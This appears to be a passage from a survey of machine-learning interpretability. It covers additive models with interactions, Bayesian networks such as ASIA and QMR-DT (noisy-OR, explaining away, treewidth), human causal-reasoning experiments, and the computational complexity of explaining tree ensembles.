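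| Dataset | Main effects only | With pairs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Year (squared error) | 85.1 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-II | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.981 |

On the house-price and Year datasets, adding pairwise interactions closed about 70% of the performance gap between models with only main effects and unlimited models. On the other four datasets, models with pairwise interactions performed as well as the unlimited ones, or very nearly, and for income and credit, main effects alone were enough.

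Xiong and colleagues propose a model that gives each input several curves and uses a gate to mix them according to the values of all the inputs. Its error on house prices was 0.451, almost as low as that of the unlimited models, and it still reports one contribution per input. But that contribution depends on the other inputs, so a graph can show only its upper and lower limits.

In one simulation, the outcome was x1 − 1/2 plus a wave in x1 whose direction depended on whether x2 was 1 or −1. An ordinary additive model fitted a nearly straight line for x1, because the two waves cancel on average. The interaction accounts for 86% of the variance apart from noise, so that line misses most of x1's effect. The new model produced a band wide enough to contain both waves. The band correctly shows that x1 has no fixed effect, but readers need the value of x2 and the workings of the gate to find where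 in the band a case lies.

Ferrere and colleagues measured how much of a trained model's behaviour low-order terms can reproduce. They trained large tree ensembles, neural networks and two kinds of additive model on six datasets, then rebuilt the predictions from main effects and, where needed, pairwise interactions. The lowest R² was 0.85, for a tree ensemble predicting diabetes, so these terms reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the predictions on every dataset.

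This R² compares the rebuilt predictions with the model's own predictions, not with real outcomes, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The shortfall from a perfect score of 1 also isn't all due to interactions among three or more inputs. The explainable boosting machine for California house prices has no terms above pairs, so an exact method would have rebuilt its predictions perfectly, but the R² was only 0.89. Ferrere and colleagues present their estimator as a deliberately simple proof of concept, and its error may account for much of the shortfall in the other models too.

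A model with a high R² can also make large errors in rare cases. In the ward where 90% of patients have each symptom, the main effects explain 95% of the variance of the intensive-care rule. But for the one patient in a hundred with neither symptom, they add up to −0.81, while the correct value is 0. A hospital relying on the main effects would need to know which patients account for the unexplained variance.

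Billa and colleagues' comparison of interpretable methods provides indirect evidence that including interactions between pairs of inputs is useful. The explainable boosting machine ranked first on the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and was slightly ahead on the 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. An earlier study had found that a rival additive model could beat it. Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's settings, which didn't allow the boosting machine any interactions, but they didn't test this separately. They also included no large ensembles or deep networks, so their results don't show what a person gives up by choosing an interpretable model.

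Low-order interactions are not enough for images. Enouen and Liu trained networks to identify 200 species of birds in photographs. An unrestricted network was right in 65.0% of cases, and an additive version, which adds up separate contributions from small patches of the image, was right in 33.2%. Accuracy rose to 45.8% when each term could combine a square of four neighbouring patches, and to 46.8% with squares of nine. Enouen and Liu conclude that the unrestricted network relies on combinations of distant patches or of more than nine, though they note that a better additive design might close some of the gap.

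### Selecting terms of higher order

SCAN, a method by Park and colleagues, looks for larger groups of inputs without listing every possible group. The model is a sum of small functions, each of which can use any of the inputs. During training, each function learns a weight for every input that shows how much it uses that input, and a setting called the temperature pushes most of these weights towards zero. After training, the program drops all weights below 0.01. The inputs that remain in a function form a group. The program adds functions with the same group into one term, then purifies the terms.

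This makes the search much faster. With 300 inputs, SCAN took 0.45 seconds for one pass through the training data, while an earlier network that fits every possible pair took about an hour. In simulations with known interactions, SCAN also distinguished real terms from false ones better than five other additive models did.

The gain in accuracy depends on the data. Madelon is an artificial dataset with many high-order interactions and 500 inputs, only a few of which matter. On this dataset, SCAN reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.818 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.894 for a large tree ensemble. On California house prices, SCAN's error was almost the same as the boosting machine's (0.471 against 0.473), and on wine quality it was higher (0.690 against 0.663). Most ordinary tabular datasets may therefore have few higher-order interactions worth modeling.

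Park and colleagues also used SCAN to predict which breast cancer patients would have no invasive cancer left after chemotherapy, based on the activity of 12,502 genes in their tumours. They trained it on 306 patients and tested it on 182 others. Its AUC was 0.726, compared with 0.714 for the boosting machine, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. SCAN kept 53 main effects, seven of the 78 million possible pairs, and one of the far more numerous possible groups of three.

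A list of 61 terms is short enough to read. Park and colleagues plot both main effects and the interaction for the strongest pair of genes, NMU and SMG5. The interaction raises the predicted chance of success when NMU is very active and SMG5 is slightly above average. The group of three genes, CHST15, CYB5A and TRIM8, appears only as a diamond in a diagram of connected genes, which shows that they act together but not how.

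Better selection leaves fewer terms to read, but doesn't make each term simpler. After purification, a term for three inputs contains only what is left after three main effects and three pairs, so its graph makes sense only alongside those six. A term for four inputs has to be read alongside 14 smaller ones, and people seem unable to follow interactions among more than about four variables. The computation grows in the same way, because SCAN has to average over 2^k subgroups to purify a group of k inputs. That is 8 subgroups for three inputs and more than a million for 20.

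Decomposing a function can make it harder to understand. Suppose a hospital calls a specialist if a patient has all of ten symptoms, each occurring independently in half of patients. Functional ANOVA turns this rule into a constant and 1,023 other terms, one for every group of symptoms, and each term adds or subtracts 1/1,024. The main effects and pairwise interactions together explain about 5% of the variance. A perfect selection method would have to keep all 1,023 terms because they are equally important, whereas a decision set would need only one rule with ten conditions.

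## Bayesian networks: local probability tables and their combined effect

A Bayesian network splits a probability distribution into small tables that are multiplied together, rather than added like the contributions to an additive model's prediction. A doctor can enter whatever they know about a patient and get the probability of any other variable in the network, because no variable is fixed as the output. Each variable is a node in a diagram, with arrows to the variables that directly depend on it, and the arrows can't form a loop. A node's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it.

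ASIA is a small network about lung diseases that researchers have used for demonstrations since 1988. It has eight yes-or-no variables. Travel affects the chance of tuberculosis, and smoking affects the chances of lung cancer and bronchitis. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both point to a node named "tuberculosis or cancer", which is true if the patient has at least one of the two. That node affects whether an X-ray looks abnormal. The node and bronchitis together affect whether the patient is short of breath.

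### One table for each variable

Each variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, give the table for tuberculosis in ASIA:

| World travel | Tuberculosis | No tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | 95% |
| No | 1% | 99% |

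To find the probability of one complete description of a patient, a program looks up one number in each table and multiplies them. In general,

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn),

where the vertical bar means "given". For ASIA, this becomes

P(all eight) = P(travel) × P(smoking) × P(tuberculosis | travel) × P(lung cancer | smoking) × P(bronchitis | smoking) × P(tuberculosis or cancer | tuberculosis, lung cancer) × P(X-ray | tuberculosis or cancer) × P(breathlessness | tuberculosis or cancer, bronchitis).

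These eight tables have 18 rows between them. A single table of all the combinations would have 256.

A specialist can check the 5% by counting cases of tuberculosis among travellers, without knowing anything about X-rays or smoking. If the hospital buys a better X-ray machine, only the X-ray table needs updating. A row also states all its conditions, whereas a rule in a rule list has the unstated condition that no earlier rule applied. The row's meaning is more stable than that of a weight in a linear model, because adding a variable elsewhere in the network doesn't change it.

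The same kind of check is possible in QMR-DT, a much larger network for diagnosing diseases in internal medicine. Each disease's table contains only one number, the probability that a patient has the disease before anyone has examined them. Shwe and Cooper (1991) explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* that these numbers came from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. Anyone with those records could check each disease's number separately.

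The missing arrows also represent assumptions, which don't appear in any table, so a person who checks only the tables has checked only part of the model. For example, ASIA has no arrow from travel to the X-ray. This means that once a doctor knows whether the patient has tuberculosis or cancer, the patient's travels provide no further information about the X-ray.

### How fast the tables grow

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs a probability table with 2^k rows, so three parents require 8 rows and ten require 1,024. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, use the example of a fictional fever that three kinds of mosquito can transmit, and remark that even in this case people may have no clear intuition about all eight rows.

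Each row in a table of 1,024 is still easy to read, but it may be impossible to check, because most rows describe combinations of diseases that no doctor has ever seen. If each of ten diseases occurs in 1% of patients, independently of the others, only about one patient in 10,000 has a particular pair and none of the others.

*Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990) reports that QMR-DT has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings (symptoms, signs and test results) and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. A finding therefore has about ten parents on average, and complete tables for all the findings would contain more than four million rows.

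### Noisy-OR

The builders of QMR-DT avoided these tables by assuming that diseases cause a finding independently. Heckerman (1989), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, explains the assumption with two diseases. Each disease, if present, may or may not cause the finding. If both are present, the finding is absent only if neither causes it. This is the noisy-OR model, a version of the logical "or" in which each cause works only some of the time.

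Suppose flu causes a cough with probability 0.6 and asthma causes one with probability 0.5. The model also needs a leak, the probability that something outside the network causes a cough, here 0.1. These three numbers determine all four rows of the probability table for cough.

| Flu | Asthma | Probability of no cough | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.9 | 10% |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 64% |
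| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 55% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 82% |

With k causes, the model needs k + 1 numbers, so ten causes require 11 numbers instead of 1,024. QMR-DT needs about 45,000 numbers for all its findings, with one for each arrow and one leak value for each finding.

Jaakkola and Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, write the model in a form that shows what it assumes. If qi is the probability that cause i produces the effect, q0 is the leak, and di is 1 when the cause is present and 0 otherwise, then

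−ln P(no effect) = θ0 + θ1d1 + … + θkdk, with θi = −ln(1 − qi).

This model is additive and has no interactions, so flu contributes 0.92 to the sum whether or not the patient has asthma. But flu raises the probability by 54 percentage points for a patient without asthma and by 27 for a patient with it.

The assumption rules out causes that strengthen or block each other. If flu and asthma together irritated the lungs so badly that 99% of such patients coughed, no noisy-OR model could match both that row and the other three. Noisy-OR also can't represent causes that work only in combination. The psychologists Rottman and Hastie give the example of a spark and oxygen, which are both necessary for a fire. Cruz and colleagues note that some researchers have criticised the routine use of noisy-OR for such reasons. The short list of numbers contains no evidence about whether the causes act independently,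 so a reader has to decide whether they do.

### A network with 448 variables

CPCS is a large Bayesian network for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (1994), Pradhan, Provan and colleagues describe how they generated it from a knowledge base for testing medical students. It has 448 nodes and 908 arrows. The nodes include diseases, findings and intermediate states of the body, and diseases can be absent, mild, moderate or severe.

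More levels make complete tables even larger. If a variable and its five parents all have four levels, the table needs 3 × 4^5 = 3,072 numbers. Pradhan and colleagues used noisy-MAX, an extension of noisy-OR in which the effect takes the highest level that any of its causes produces. By their formula, noisy-MAX needs only 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 numbers.

The old knowledge base rated how often one thing led to another on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings into probabilities. They still had to assess more than 560 other probabilities, for the 74 risk factors and for the leaks of the remaining nodes. They also corrected many small errors by hand, such as nodes whose possible values were not mutually exclusive. The tables were readable enough for people to find such mistakes, but the work was considerable.

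The diagram was too large for the available software, so Pradhan and colleagues wrote a program that shows a selected node with only its ancestors and descendants. Hiding part of a network changes some of the numbers that remain. In the cough example, suppose asthma affects 10% of patients and causes a cough in 5% of all patients. If a program hides asthma, the leak has to rise from 10% to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. The flu number stays the same, but the leak now covers every cause except flu, including asthma.

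The researchers report a proof that this correction preserves the probability of the effect if the network is arranged in levels, with no arrows within a level. But some information is still lost. For example, in a network without asthma, a patient's wheezing can't help identify the cause of the cough.

### Explaining away

Even if every table is small and correct, the network can imply relations that no table contains. Suppose flu and asthma independently affect 10% of patients each, and a patient coughs if and only if they have at least one. The network has a one-number table for each disease and a four-row table for the cough.

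| Flu | Asthma | Share of all patients | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1% | Yes |
| Yes | No | 9% | Yes |
| No | Yes | 9% | Yes |
| No | No | 81% | No |

A cough occurs in 19% of patients, including the 10% who have flu. Hearing a cough therefore raises the probability of flu from 0.1 to 10/19, or 0.53. The probability of asthma rises to 0.53 too. If the doctor then learns that the patient has asthma, that explains the cough, and the probability of flu falls back to 0.1. If the doctor learns instead that the patient doesn't have asthma, flu becomes certain.

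This pattern is called explaining away. Flu and asthma have no arrow between them and are independent in the general population, but among people who cough, each is evidence against the other. To see this, a reader has to combine all three tables and reason against the direction of the arrows.

Explaining away can also reverse. Suppose the doctor can't hear the patient and relies on a note about the cough that is right nine times out of ten. If the note records a cough, the probability of flu is 36%, and learning of asthma lowers it to 10%. If the note records no cough, the probability of flu is only 1.3%, and learning of asthma raises it to 10%, because the patient must be coughing and the note must be wrong. Learning of asthma can therefore lower or raise the probability of flu without any change to the tables.

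Under noisy-OR, the causes stay independent in one situation. As Cruz and colleagues explain, when a doctor knows for certain that the effect is absent, learning about one cause doesn't change the probability of another. This is because the probability of no effect is a product with a separate factor for each cause.

### What marginals leave out

In their survey table, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify a Bayesian network as decomposable when a reader has to break it down into marginals. For a coughing patient, the marginals are easy to read, at 53% for flu and 53% for asthma. Both are correct, but a reader who treats the two diseases as independent and multiplies these numbers gets the wrong probability for every combination.

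| Patient who coughs | From the marginals | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 28% | 5% |
| Flu only | 25% | 47% |
| Asthma only | 25% | 47% |
| Neither disease | 22% | 0% |

Multiplying the marginals gives more than a quarter of coughing patients both diseases, when the true figure is one in nineteen. It also gives a fifth of them neither disease, which is impossible in this network.

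Whether the marginals are enough depends on the decision. A doctor who only has to decide whether to prescribe a flu drug needs just the marginal probability of flu. Judging whether the patient will need two drugs, or whether a negative flu test means that the patient has asthma, requires the joint distribution. QMR-DT includes 534 diseases, so the marginals are a list of 534 numbers, while the joint distribution covers 2^534 combinations. Any summary short enough to read therefore has to leave out some of the information in the joint distribution.

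### Treewidth

Computing even one marginal can be hard. The obvious method adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of the other variables, and 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10^30 combinations. A better method removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, a program multiplies all the tables that include it and sums over its values, which produces a new table for the other variables in those tables.

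In a chain of 100 variables, each depending only on the one before, combining the local tables is easy. Removing the first variable leaves a table for the second, removing the second leaves a table for the third, and so on. The program never handles more than two variables at once, so it needs only about a hundred small steps.

In other networks, the program has to put many variables into the same table. Observing a cough connects flu and asthma, so the program has to consider them together. If the cough has ten possible causes, it may have to consider all ten together. Treewidth measures this difficulty. It is one less than the number of variables in the largest table the program needs if it removes variables in the best order. A chain has a treewidth of 1. The time and memory required grow exponentially with treewidth.

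A network can have a large treewidth even if all its conditional probability tables are tiny. Suppose 400 yes-or-no variables form a 20-by-20 grid, and each depends on its neighbours above and to the left. No table has more than four rows, so a person could check them all in an afternoon. But the treewidth is at least 20, so removing the variables in any order produces a table for at least 21 variables, with more than two million entries. For a 100-by-100 grid, the table would have more than 10^30 entries.

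Jaakkola and Jordan measured the problem in QMR-DT on a set of difficult diagnostic cases. In the median case, the largest group of variables that a general method has to treat together had about 150 members, so its table would have more than 10^45 entries.

Heckerman's algorithm, Quickscore, avoids this table by using the noisy-OR assumption. Absent findings add very little work, because their probabilities split into one factor per disease. Each finding that is present can double the work. On the computers of the late 1990s, such methods could handle about 20 present findings, but the median case had 36 and the largest had 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would take an average of 50 years per case. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more present findings in the same time.

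Exact inference is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that seem intractable. Approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard too. Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding that the two are equally difficult in practice, because approximations can work well for many models, as they do in physics. Their own method replaces the probability of a present finding with a simpler bound that has a separate factor for each disease, so the finding no longer makes the diseases depend on one another. In effect, the method makes the model more decomposable than it is, then adjusts the bounds to keep the error small.

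### How people judge competing causes

A rough sense of how causes compete might be enough to understand a network, since doctors don't calculate exact probabilities in their heads. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tested whether people have this sense. They showed 51 students a diagram with two causes and one effect, followed by 32 cases, one at a time. Each cause was present in half the cases and, acting alone, produced the effect half the time. The effect never occurred without a cause. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have one of the causes, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

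| What the students knew | Correct probability of the cause | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effect and the other cause are present | 60% | 70% |
| The effect is present, the other cause is unknown | 71% | 59% |
| The effect is present, the other cause is absent | 100% | 69% |

The answers show no explaining away. In the last row, the students could have worked out the answer by elimination, since something must have caused the effect and only one possible cause was left. They did no better there than when the other cause was present.

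The students also had trouble with missing arrows. In a chain where X affects Y and Y affects Z, someone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. The correct answer was 75% whether Z was present or absent, but the students answered 78% when it was present and 59% when it was absent. Across all the questions of this kind, 44 of the 51 students gave higher answers when the irrelevant variable was present.

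A second experiment, with 50 students, used quantities from 0 to 100 instead of yes-or-no variables. These students did explain away, but not enough. For a given value of the effect, each extra point on one cause should have lowered their estimate of the other by 0.8 points. The average reduction was between 0.14 and 0.42 points (95% confidence interval).

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer similar questions, and analysed the answers of the 26 participants who met a minimum standard of accuracy. When these participants learned that the other cause was absent, they should have raised their estimate by 28.6 percentage points, but they raised it by an average of 0.46. Longer deadlines made their answers more accurate overall but didn't improve this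 adjustment. Twenty seconds is short, and nobody could use pen and paper, so the result is better evidence about intuition than about careful analysis.

Cruz and colleagues suggest that people may explain away less when they assume that the causes reinforce each other, in which case a smaller adjustment could be reasonable. This can't fully account for Rottman and Hastie's results, because their students had seen cases that showed how the causes combined. Rottman and Hastie expect people to do better when causes are rare or very strong, or when they know a concrete mechanism. For instance, a doctor may assume that a patient won't have two rare diseases at once.

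That shortcut has its own risk. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, a study of legal reasoning, found that people usually changed their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. It attributed some of these errors to a zero-sum fallacy, in which people treat two explanations as rivals even though both could be true. So people can explain away too little or too much, depending on the situation.

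According to a theory described in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025), people reason correctly when they have enough mental resources and make systematic errors when they don't, which may explain part of the problem. The experiments above involved only three variables, so it would be surprising if people handled a network of 448 better without help.

### Explanations in words

In *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) writes that the nodes and probabilities in these networks have clear meanings, "and yet large networks are daunting". In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) also note that people have trouble understanding the networks despite their reputation for transparency. Researchers have therefore developed programs that explain how particular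 observations lead to a conclusion.

The method of Sevilla and colleagues divides the reasoning into "factor arguments", which are routes through the network from one or more observations to the variable of interest. For a patient in ASIA with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, the program gives roughly this explanation: the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely, and since the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes strongly more likely. The program chooses words such as "weakly" and "strongly" according to the change in log-odds. "Strongly" covers changes from 1 to 10, so it can describe both a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 50% to 99.9%.

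Before presenting two arguments separately, the program has to check that they don't interact. Sevilla and colleagues give an example in which C occurs exactly when A and B both do, and A and B each have a probability of 1/2. The probability of C is initially 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Learning A triples the odds, and so does learning B. Learning both makes C certain, but someone who read these as two separate arguments would multiply the odds by nine and conclude that C has a probability of 75%. The program detects that the combined effect differs from the product of the separate effects, and presents the two as one argument.

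The method merges arguments only if the difference exceeds a threshold, so some of the arguments it keeps separate still interact slightly. Searching for interactions is also slow, because the number of routes grows extremely quickly with the size of the network, and the number of combinations grows even faster. Sevilla and colleagues limited each argument to two routes and tested the method on seven networks with up to 37 nodes. The probabilities implied by the arguments differed from those of a standard algorithm by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network, but ranked cases in nearly the same order. The researchers recommend the method for networks with about 20 nodes and a treewidth of 2. It is therefore hard to use on dense networks, where people most need explanations.

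Sevilla and colleagues also tested the explanations on 25 people who worked in computing and engineering, and excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. They compared factor arguments with an older method, which lists the evidence for and against a conclusion, and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed. All three came with pictures of the network. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the change. Factor arguments scored 4.1, the plain statement 3.24 and the older method 3.15. In a direct comparison, participants chose factor arguments 27 times out of 41.

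These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the network. Participants didn't have to predict what it would do next, and some complained of too much detail. The test used ASIA, which has eight nodes, so it doesn't show whether the method helps with networks too large to take in at a glance. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods* earlier compared four ways to explain Bayesian networks to medical users, and also measured perceived understanding.

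In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) report what they believe is the largest user study of such explanations so far. Most participants grasped the basic ideas of a Bayesian network, and explanations that described the main routes separately improved their ratings of understanding and trust. But people often considered predictions justified even without an explanation, so higher trust is weak evidence that someone has followed the reasoning.

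An experiment with objective questions gave less clear results. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, showed 240 people cause-and-effect diagrams about private tutoring and interest rates. Half also read a direct description of the relations, and the other half read the same facts in a story with fictional characters. Everyone then answered six questions, such as which variables to hold constant when estimating an effect.

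In the main analysis, the story multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.55, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have been much worse or much better than the direct description. A second analysis gave 1.89, with an interval that started just above 1, the value for no effect. All the participants had both a diagram and a text, so the experiment didn't test how much either text adds to a diagram alone.

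Deng and colleagues also watched 24 people who could switch between the diagram and both texts. They usually began with the diagram and the numbers to get an overview. They turned to the texts when the direction of a relation was unclear, a mechanism was unfamiliar, or several paths competed, and then checked their conclusions against another source. This suggests that the diagram works well for single connections and people look for help when they have to combine them.

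A chat assistant could provide such help on demand. Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts*, built one based on a large language model and tried it with modellers and an expert in French breadmaking. Their feedback revealed some unique advantages but also many challenges. Such an assistant can phrase an explanation for a particular reader, but a reader who can't combine the tables without help will struggle to notice if the explanation is wrong.

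### Correlated weights in Bayesian regression

Marginals can mislead in the same way when the unknown quantities are a model's own parameters. Bayesian regression starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights for its inputs and updates it with the data. The resulting posterior distribution shows which combinations of weights remain plausible. Software usually summarises it in a table where each row gives the average and range of one weight's marginal.

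Suppose a hospital predicts the length of stay from two measures of the severity of an illness, both on a standardised scale and with a correlation of 0.98. It has data on 100 patients, the random variation in their stays has a standard deviation of one day, and the initial distribution of the weights is nearly flat. The data might then give this posterior:

| Quantity | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
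| Weight of the first measure | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Weight of the second measure | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Sum of the two weights | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The sum of the two weights is almost certainly close to 1, so severity clearly matters. Someone who read only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that neither measure clearly matters, because both ranges include zero. As with blood pressure in two units, the data can't show how to divide the effect between the measures. The weights have a posterior correlation of −0.98, so when one is high, the other is almost always low.

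This is another example of explaining away. The two weights are independent before the hospital looks at its data. The observed stays depend on both, so given the data, a higher value for one weight implies a lower value for the other. If another study established that the first weight was 1, the best estimate of the second would fall from 0.5 to about 0.01.

A Bayesian model at least records this ambiguity, whereas ordinary regression software can report a single pair of weights that looks definite. But a reader can see the ambiguity only by looking at the weights together, for example in a chart of one against the other, which would show a long, thin diagonal band. Charts of pairs are not always enough. If the hospital had ten nearly identical measures of severity, each pair of weights would have a correlation of only about −0.11, and no chart of two weights would show that the data determine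 the sum of all ten.

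## Ensembles: when each member is readable and the vote is not

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by a vote or a sum. Suppose a hospital should alert a doctor when a patient has at least two of three warning signs, x1, x2 and x3. A tree with one test can check only one sign. Each of the three trees is right about six of the eight combinations of signs. No two of them are wrong about the same combination, so a majority vote among them is right about all eight.

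Real ensembles rarely do this well, because their members share some of their mistakes. If the errors of k trees each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of the trees' average has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 trees reduces the variance to a hundredth of a single tree's. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of trees can reduce it by more than half. Training methods are therefore designed to make the trees differ. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting trains each new tree on the errors that the earlier ones left.

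*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that the statistician Leo Breiman called random forests "A+ predictors" but gave them an F for interpretability. The thousands of trees in an explainable boosting machine add up to one readable curve per input, so the number of trees alone doesn't explain the F. This simplification isn't available when each tree uses several inputs, or when a vote turns the trees' sum into a yes or no.

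### A reason that no tree gives

For the patient (1, 1, 0), the first two trees vote for an alert and the third votes against it. The first tree's explanation is "x1 is present, so alert", but a patient with x1 alone gets no alert. This patient's alert is guaranteed only by x1 and x2 together, and no tree tests both.

| Patient (x1, x2, x3) | Votes for an alert | Prediction | Minimal sufficient reasons |
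|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | Alert | Any two of the signs |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | Alert | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | No alert | x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No alert | The absence of any two signs |

The vote also creates an interaction, although no tree contains one. If the signs are independent and each occurs in half of patients, functional ANOVA splits the vote into the constant 1/2, three main effects of ±1/4 and a three-way interaction of ±1/4. There are no two-way interactions, so a program that checks only pairs of signs would miss the three-way interaction, which accounts for a quarter of the vote's variance.

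A person can always explain a vote correctly by taking enough trees on the winning side to form a majority and listing all the conditions on their paths. While those conditions hold, none of these trees can change its vote. For (1, 1, 0), the list is x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. In a forest of 101 trees, the list combines conditions from at least 51 paths, and many of them may be unnecessary.

Finding unnecessary conditions is much harder in a forest than in a single tree. With a single tree, a program lets one input vary and looks for a leaf with a different prediction that the patient could now reach. In a forest, most trees may have such a leaf, but the program must determine whether enough of them can change their votes for the same patient. It can't do this by checking the trees one at a time.

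### Interpretability as the cost of an answer

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's predictions. Under this measure, a kind of model is interpretable if a computer can answer those questions efficiently.

They imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers. The journal could tell an author the smallest change that would have altered the prediction, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. It could give a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as that it rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Or it could give the share of cases with a given outcome when some inputs are fixed, such as that it accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite the journal.

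An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30, and this doubles each time n increases by one. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to require a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

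Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question falls in a lower complexity class for the first kind. By this standard, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks on every question they examined, and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks on all of them except counting cases. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall, because the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find in a linear model and counting is easier in a tree.

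The method for linear models also works on the three-tree vote, which predicts an alert when x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2. It ranks the inputs by how strongly their current values support the prediction, then fixes them in that order until the remaining inputs can't change the prediction. For (1, 1, 0), fixing x1 guarantees a total of at least 1, and fixing x2 as well guarantees at least 2, which is enough for an alert. Any vote of one-test trees on yes-or-no inputs is a linear model of this kind, so finding the reasons for its predictions stays easy however many trees it has.

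### One model compared with a vote

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles on five questions. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. "Hard" problems are as hard as any in NP, or as hard as proving that an NP search would find nothing. "Harder" problems require a program to search for a set of inputs and, for each candidate set, to search for a patient who disproves it. The "hardest" problems require counting all the solutions rather than finding one.

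| Question about a prediction | One tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that alters the prediction? | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Harder | Easy | Harder |
| With these inputs fixed, what share of cases get the same prediction? | Easy | Hardest | Hardest | Hardest |
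| What is an input's Shapley value? | Easy | Hardest | Hardest | Hardest |

Voting makes every question harder for trees. For linear models, it doesn't change the last two rows, because those questions are already in the hardest class for a single model. If the weights are small whole numbers, though, both questions become manageable for a single linear model but stay hard for a vote among such models.

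Neural networks show no such gap. A program can quickly merge several networks into one larger network that also counts their votes, so answering questions about an ensemble is no harder than answering them about a single network. This suggests that voting reduces interpretability only when the members are simple enough to be interpretable on their own.

### Two tests per tree are enough

Bassan and colleagues proved that keeping an ensemble's members tiny does not keep it interpretable, because all five questions remain hard to answer even if no member exceeds a fixed size. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that two tests per tree are enough to make sufficient reasons hard to find for majority votes of trees.

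Their proof turns a known hard problem into a vote. The problem is to find a group of a given size in which everyone knows everyone else. Suppose four people might come to a dinner, and the only two who have never met are Ana and Ben. These 13 trees vote yes exactly when at least three people come and all of them know each other:

- Four identical trees vote no if both Ana and Ben come, and yes otherwise.
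- Four trees, one for each person, vote yes if that person comes.
- Five trees always vote no.

A majority needs seven votes. If Ana and the other two people come without Ben, the first four trees and three of the next four vote yes, for a total of seven. Only four trees vote yes if all four people come, and at most six do if only two come.

When nobody comes, the answer is no. To check whether the answer would stay no whoever came, a program has to determine whether any suitable group exists. This is trivial with four people, but a hundred people form more than 10^20 groups of 20. A method that could quickly check sufficient reasons in every vote of two-test trees could also quickly solve every problem of this kind.

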